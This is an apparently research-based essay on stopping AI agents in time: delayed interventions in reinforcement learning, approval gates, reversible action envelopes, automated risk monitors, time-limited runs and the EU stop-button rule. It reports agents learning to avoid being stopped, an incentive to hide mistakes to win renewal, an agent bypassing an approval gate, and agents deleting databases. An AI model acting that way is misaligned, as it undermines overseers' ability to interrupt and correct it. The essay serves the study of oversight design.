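The RLIF results for delays of 4 to 20 steps are too uncertain to rank, but at 32 steps the method had clearly failed. The penalty arrives so long after the mistake that it is hard to link to the action that caused it. RIFT has the same problem, but it can also rely on its prior policy. When Pronovost and colleagues gave it a prior policy trained only on the intervention signal, which succeeded in nearly 50% of runs, RIFT barely changed that rate. RIFT probably tolerates delay because of what the agent had learned before anyone stopped it.

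If an agent takes 50 steps a second, 32 steps last 0.64 seconds and the longest delay in the experiment lasts 1.28 seconds. A human supervisor would usually need longer than that to notice a problem and stop the agent.

The figures do not show that late stops prevented anything. If a run ended before the stop was due, the program counted the stop as arriving on the last step, so the agent learned from it even when it was too late to change the outcome. A method could score 99% regardless of how many crashes occurred in training. In both the experiment and the theorem, success means that the agent eventually behaves well, but the experiment measured this after about 2.5 million steps, while the theorem concerns infinitely many.

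The standard for good learning also differs between the theorem and the experiment. Orseau and Armstrong count it as a failure when the warehouse robot stays indoors to avoid being carried in from the rain. Pronovost and colleagues saw similar behavior when they used RLIF to land a simulated spacecraft under a supervisor who stopped it for descending too fast near the ground. The spacecraft never landed, because RLIF learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground. RIFT also learned to avoid being stopped, but did so by landing gently.

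Whether an agent should learn from interruptions depends on why people interrupt it. If people stop a box-sorting robot because of rain, the interruption is no evidence of how well it sorts. But if they stop an autopilot because its descent is dangerous, it should learn to avoid such descents. An agent that treats both interruptions the same way will handle one of them wrongly.

### When ending a run teaches avoidance

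Pronovost and colleagues also found that designers can unintentionally teach an agent to avoid stops. When an emergency stop ends a run, the effect on learning depends on how the learning program records it. If the program marks the stop as a true ending, the learning target is the reward alone, whereas if it marks the run as cut short, the target also includes γV(s′), the discounted value of the state the agent had reached.

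Suppose that value is 10, γ is 0.99 and the designers attach no penalty to being stopped. The target is then 9.9 if the run was cut short and 0 if it truly ended, so recording a stop as an ending makes the agent appear to lose 9.9. In the experiment, the reward for interventions was zero throughout, so the policy should not have changed. But when stops were recorded as endings, the agent learned to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed.

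The algorithm was off-policy, like Q-learning, which passes Orseau and Armstrong's test. It still learned to avoid the stops, because the records made each one look like the end of the episode. Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee covers only interruptions that replace the agent's actions while the environment keeps running. Rainbow needed a small code change in DeepMind's off-switch test for a similar reason. Whether a real agent learns to avoid its stop button can therefore depend on a single line of code that records stops, which theorems about the algorithm don't cover.

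### Missed stops, false alarms and late takeovers

Supervisors also miss some problems entirely. When the simulated supervisor overlooked 99% of the steps at which it should have pressed the button, agents trained with RIFT still succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 20% for RLIF. A supervisor that reacts to only 1% of bad steps has a 63% chance of reacting at least once to bad behaviour that lasts 100 steps, so over many runs the agent still learns to avoid that behaviour.

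False alarms did more damage. When the supervisor was 99% likely to stop even a good run at some point, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's, because the agent rarely reached the later part of its task. So a supervisor who often misses mistakes can be better for teaching an agent than one who often stops it for no reason. The opposite may well be true for preventing harm, since failing to stop one deletion can do more harm than many needless pauses.

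Delay matters more when the agent learns by copying what the person does after taking over. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a vehicle veers off course and an expert takes the wheel just before it hits a tree. The vehicle learns to avoid a tree at the last moment but not to stay on course. They tested this with a simulated humanoid robot and a simulated expert, using equal amounts of data. The average reward was 4,165 with little delay, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 with a long one. The robot's runs ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

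Learning from the timing of takeovers can make an agent behave even worse if the method assumes that people take over promptly. In a highway simulation, an older method called EIL learned to avoid states shortly before a takeover and to favour states outside the 30 steps before one. When people took over late, bad driving could fall outside that window and count as good. The resulting cars were the fastest of all, and every one crashed or left the road.

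Because people are poor at estimating exact delays, Zhu and colleagues asked the experts to rate afterwards how late they had been on a coarse scale from 1 to 4. A 1 meant a minor mistake, and a 4 meant that the car had already crashed or that the takeover came too late to prevent a crash. With these ratings, 34% of runs using their method, LfDI, ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for a method that only copied the experts. When LfDI used targets set in advance instead of the experts' ratings, the share was 58%.

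They also added drives that nobody had supervised and gave every crash in them a 4. Without this data, 50% of LfDI's runs ended early. Training on these crashes thus improved the driving considerably, and collecting them was reasonable because crashes in a simulator do no harm.

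## Ways to give the human enough time

Designers can change what an agent can do before a person responds, though they can do little to make people notice and decide faster. They can hold an action until somebody approves it, make its effects reversible, let a program stop the agent, or end every run that nobody renews. Each method makes one of the assumptions behind the shutdown results true in practice, but it usually slows the agent down or takes up somebody's attention.

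### Approval before irreversible actions

An approval gate holds an action until a person or a check allows it. This enforces the first assumption of the off-switch game, that the action does not begin before the human decides, so the stop delay no longer matters for gated actions. The gate also makes Carey and Everitt's caution condition easy to meet. Gating every action would be slow, so designers can limit the gate to irreversible actions.

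Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested a gate of this kind with a language model in place of the human. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, on tasks such as paying customers compensation for late deliveries. Five of the agents' tools counted as irreversible: issuing a refund, cancelling an order, sending an email, adjusting the stock and declaring the task complete. Before each of these actions, the supervising model was given the run so far and the pending action, and it let the action proceed or replaced it with another. It could step in only once per run, and it was not told whether the run would fail.

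The test used 87 recorded runs, 62 failed and 25 successful. When the supervisor stepped in, the software restored the simulation to the moment before the action, replaced the action, and let the same agent continue from there five times. It then did the same with the agent's original action. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of stepping in.

| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it stepped in (of 62) | Gain in success rate on failing runs | False alarms (of 25) | Tokens written per check |
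|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 points | 2 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 points | 3 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 points | 1 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 points | 8 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 points | 3 | 1,008 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, but even the best raised the success rate by less than half. Choosing the right moment and the right correction was harder than detecting a problem. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better (45.2 points) when it could read a whole failed run afterwards and choose where to correct it. As a live supervisor, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards.

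False alarms did almost no harm, because the agent carried on after the replacement and usually finished its task. A gate that ended the run would have discarded good work. False alarms would also make up a larger share of alarms in ordinary use, where fewer runs would fail than the 71% that failed in testing. If only one run in 100 failed, a supervisor with 3 false alarms in 25 good runs would raise about 12 false alarms for every failing run it caught.

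The experiment provides little evidence about human supervisors. An average run has 17 irreversible actions, and a model can review 17 requests without getting bored, as a person might. The simulation also paused while the supervisor was thinking, and the two best supervisors wrote by far the most before answering. At 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would need about 87 seconds per check, or 25 minutes for a run in which it never stepped in. In a real shop, orders and stock would change during that time. A gate can therefore satisfy one assumption of the off-switch game while making another less realistic, namely that the world does not change while the supervisor decides.

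A model used as the supervisor may share the agent's blind spots. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that models with similar training tend to fail on the same cases, so two checks protect less than their separate error rates suggest. In the shop, though, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of the 62 failing runs and was also one of the two best supervisors. Sharing a model did not ruin the check there, but these agents were making honest mistakes, not trying to get something past the gate.

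A gate also needs a correct list of irreversible actions, and the agent must not be able to bypass it. Amazon's agent Kiro bypassed one when it inherited an engineer's access.

### Effects that people can reverse

Some actions can't wait for approval. Ghanem gives examples from computer security, where a system may have to slow down a burst of login attempts with stolen passwords or cut off a machine that is leaking data. Ghanem compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the time available is shorter, nobody can approve each action, and the choice is between letting the system act within limits and not automating the action at all.

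An accountable person defines an "action envelope" in advance, containing only actions the organisation can reverse on a timescale it can tolerate. The system takes these actions at its own speed, and people audit them afterwards. Any other action must wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the system can't take it. For example, the envelope could include an automatically expiring block on an internet address, or an update installed on a few machines first, with automatic rollback.

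An envelope lengthens the intervention window enough for a slow stop to work. For the actions inside it, the agent can also always return to an earlier state, as the proofs about Q-learning assume. Ghanem notes that the database deleted by Replit's agent was restored from a snapshot, so reversibility limited the damage after the founder's instruction had failed to. But the paper's rule for assigning actions is looser than its definition of the envelope, because it also lets a system take an urgent, irreversible action if an independent check exists for the property at stake. The window for such an action is as short as before, so preventing harm depends on the check.

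Keeping an agent's actions reversible requires slowing it down or giving it more storage. Suppose the file-deleting agent has no recycle bin, and its owner wants to lose no more than 10 of the 1,000 files in the 11 seconds before a stop takes effect. She would have to limit the agent to about 0.9 files a second, and the 20-second job would take 18 minutes. With a recycle bin, the agent could keep its speed, but the bin would need room for 550 files if she is watching, or all 1,000 if she looks only after the job is done.

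Actions that are individually reversible can do permanent damage together. Suppose the bin holds only 500 files and discards the oldest when it is full. The owner could restore any file immediately after the agent deleted it, so a check of each action on its own would find nothing irreversible. But by the time the stop takes effect, after 11 seconds, the bin has permanently discarded 50 files.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a version of this problem in which no data disappears. An agent has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. It searches the customer database, reads customers' emails, saves what it finds in a working file and sends a message through an outside email service. Each step is ordinary, but the message includes raw customer data. Reading the emails changes nothing, so there is nothing to reverse, but it turns a later message that would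 have been harmless into a leak. An envelope therefore needs rules about sequences of actions, such as one that stops an agent from sending anything outside the company once it has read customer records.

### Letting a program press the button

A program can apply such a rule without waiting for a person. Orseau and Armstrong's model allows this because the signal that the initiation function responds to need not come from a human. Their learning guarantee also holds for an automatic trigger. A program that predicts harm before it happens also satisfies the assumption that a signal arrives before the action it concerns.

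Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that makes such predictions. It tracks the most sensitive data an agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules turn this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. They used 285 simulated runs to estimate the probability of moving from each level to every other in one step.

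These probabilities also give the risk over several steps. At the mild level, an agent has a 13% chance of a violation on the next step. It has a 74% chance of staying at mild, where it faces the same 13% again, and a 13% chance of moving to elevated, where the risk is 7%. The chance of a violation within two steps is therefore

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

and within five steps it is 46%. The monitor uses separate probabilities for four categories of task and intervenes when the risk passes a threshold. Dhodapkar and Pishori compared it with three simpler methods on 72 further runs, 38 of which ended in a violation.

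| Method | Violations detected | False alarms | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag certain tools | 44.7% | 55.9% | under 0.01 ms |
| Language model judges each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% | 588 ms |
| Language model also sees recent steps | 57.9% | 47.1% | 646 ms |
| Monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% | under 0.01 ms |

The monitor gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning. For an agent that takes 5 seconds per step, that is 18.5 seconds, which is longer than the 11 seconds the file store's owner needs. For an agent that takes 50 steps per second, the warning is only about 0.07 seconds, so only an automatic stop would come in time.

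However, the monitor's success may depend little on predicting how individual runs develop. Across all 357 runs, all 100 communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks, but only 6 of the 157 technical ones. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept these proportions when they chose the test runs, which should therefore include about 20 communication runs and 20 data-handling runs, 4 of them safe. A rule that flagged every run in those two categories, and no others, would detect 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and raise false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%), the same rates as the monitor's.

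The test therefore doesn't show that the monitor can distinguish a dangerous run from a safe one of the same kind. Some of the violations may also have been false alarms. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the monitor detects that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent had removed that data from the email.

Even a much better predictor would only move the human's judgement to the design of the trigger, where somebody has to decide what counts as a violation and how much risk to accept. Dhodapkar and Pishori call the threshold a policy decision, and think it should be lower for a medical agent than for a coding assistant. Ghanem accepts that an independent program may trigger a halt, but wants a person to be responsible for trusting it and setting its thresholds.

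If a person sets a threshold in advance, they can spend a week choosing it. But the human in the off-switch game is useful because she knows what the particular action the robot proposes is worth, and a threshold set beforehand can't include that knowledge.

A trigger that pauses the agent to ask the human, instead of stopping it for good, can still use what she knows. The robot's belief about an action's value might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, with a trigger that flags 94.7% of bad actions and 11.8% of good ones, regardless of the stakes. If every flag stops the action for good, the robot's expected value is 0.95, which is worse than the 1 it would get with no trigger. If every flag instead brings in a rational human who answers without delay, the expected value is 1.079. This is close to the 1.083 the robot would get by asking about every action, and she would see only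 a quarter of them.

### Runs that end unless somebody renews them

A time limit, unlike a gate or a trigger, doesn't need a person or a program to recognise a problem. The agent runs for a set period, pauses, and continues only if somebody renews the run, so the designers don't have to assume that the human notices anything or answers at all. They can shorten the period as agents become more dangerous. They can also nest the limits, so that a person renews a main agent every few days and the main agent renews its short-lived helpers.

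A 5-second limit would cap the file-deleting agent's damage at 250 files even if nobody was watching. But if the agent became twice as fast, the same limit would allow 500. A limit on the number of deletions would cap the damage at any speed, and an initiation function can count deletions as easily as seconds.

A pause helps only if something changes during it. Dhodapkar and Pishori's published probabilities, which combine all four categories of task, imply that an agent starting at the safe level has about a 53% chance of a violation within ten steps. Splitting those ten steps into five runs of two makes no difference if nobody checks the agent and each run keeps the data and access of the last. If every run starts afresh, the chance of at least one violation falls to about 23%. But few useful jobs fit into two steps, and an agent that loses its data and access at every pause will struggle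 with longer ones.

Orseau and Armstrong left for future work the case of a nightly interruption at 2 a.m., which also happens without anyone requesting it. They wanted the agent both to accept the interruption and to prepare for it, so that its tasks would suffer as little as possible, and thought this might need a completely different solution. Their definition of safe interruptibility does not suit this case, because an agent that meets it ends up acting as if nobody will interrupt it again. An agent that anticipates the stop can put its work in order at 1:55, but it can also rush through a risky job before 2:00.

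If training gives an agent credit for what it achieves after its run is renewed, the agent has a reason to seek renewal, perhaps by hiding its mistakes from whoever decides. To prevent this, designers could end the credit at the time limit even if the run continues. They would also have to make sure that the agent can pause safely.

### How much approval people can give

Gates and renewals both require human attention, which is limited, and frequent requests can use up the time an agent was meant to save. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of the 17 irreversible actions in an average shop run would need 8.5 minutes per run.

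Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that users who have to approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. People tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and agree more readily if they see it before forming their own view. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Long reliance on automation can also weaken the skills that people need to spot a mistake. Much of this evidence comes from other kinds of automation, and the paper includes no new experiment. The review supports the claim that repeated approvals make people less careful, but doesn't establish how many approvals are too many.

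Ghanem expects that when there are many actions, auditing a sample of those inside an envelope would catch more mistakes than asking a person to approve every one. Ghanem presents this as an untested hypothesis, and simple arithmetic suggests that it holds only if approval works very badly. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them bad, and a tired person who has to approve them all catches 20% of the bad ones, or 2 a day. If that person instead audits 50 random actions carefully and catches 90% of the bad ones among them, they would catch only 0.45 a day on average. The audit would catch more only if approval caught fewer than 4.5% of bad actions.

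An audit can do better than this if the agent's mistakes share a cause, because finding one may lead to the others. But it comes after the action, so it prevents lasting harm only if someone can still undo the effects. Asking for approval of the 50 riskiest actions may well be better than either method. If 8 of the 10 bad actions were among them and the person caught 90% of those, she would stop about 7 a day. This approach depends heavily on how well a rule or a trigger selects the requests she sees.

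Ghanem suggests that organisations measure how well their reviewers cope by comparing the typical review time with the time available, counting how many deliberately planted faults the reviewers catch, and holding drills to time how long it takes to halt a system. Such drills would measure much of the stop delay directly, which incident records rarely allow.

### The EU's stop-button rule

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The procedure must let the system halt in a safe state. Perez points out that the rule leaves open who may order a stop, on what evidence, and who is responsible if nobody acts in time.

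The provision also sets no maximum time for the halt, so a button that stops the file-deleting agent after 11 seconds would seem to satisfy the wording just as well as one that stops it after 1 second. The safe-state requirement concerns the system's final condition, so an agent that deleted every file and then halted cleanly might also pass.

The rule does not yet apply. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It adds that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it falls under certain product-safety laws or is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

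This classification doesn't depend on how quickly an agent can do damage. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) class an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk. For an agent that writes, tests and deploys code, they list only the Act's transparency duties and, for some products, a separate cybersecurity law. If they are right, the stop-button rule probably would not have covered the coding agents that deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS.

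Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because agents are meant to work largely without people. They argue that occasional checks don't equip regulators to oversee agents or to intervene when necessary. Before the EU settled the postponement, Nannini and colleagues set out twelve steps providers can take to comply with the existing law. The most basic task, in their view, is to list everything an agent can do to outside systems, along with its data flows and the people it affects. Designers would need much the same list to decide which actions to put behind a gate. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

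Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Just three, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation. He also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of economic or informational harm mostly lacked anyone with clear authority to act.

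Perez proposes a reform with two layers. The first would require operators to maintain a way to stop an agent at every site where someone could halt it, give public authorities emergency powers over the underlying infrastructure, and give supervisors access to the evidence they need. These measures could shorten the stop delay, especially when people are searching for a control that works. The second layer would provide backup channels and measures to contain and repair the harm when a stop fails or comes too late. He also argues that regulation should use gates and permissions to limit what a system can do before any stop is needed.

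A law could also address speed by requiring providers to measure the stop delay and show that it is shorter than the intervention window for each serious harm. A stop button operated by a person would fail this test for a command that erases a disk in under a second, so the provider would have to require approval before the command runs, make it reversible, or remove it from the agent's tools.
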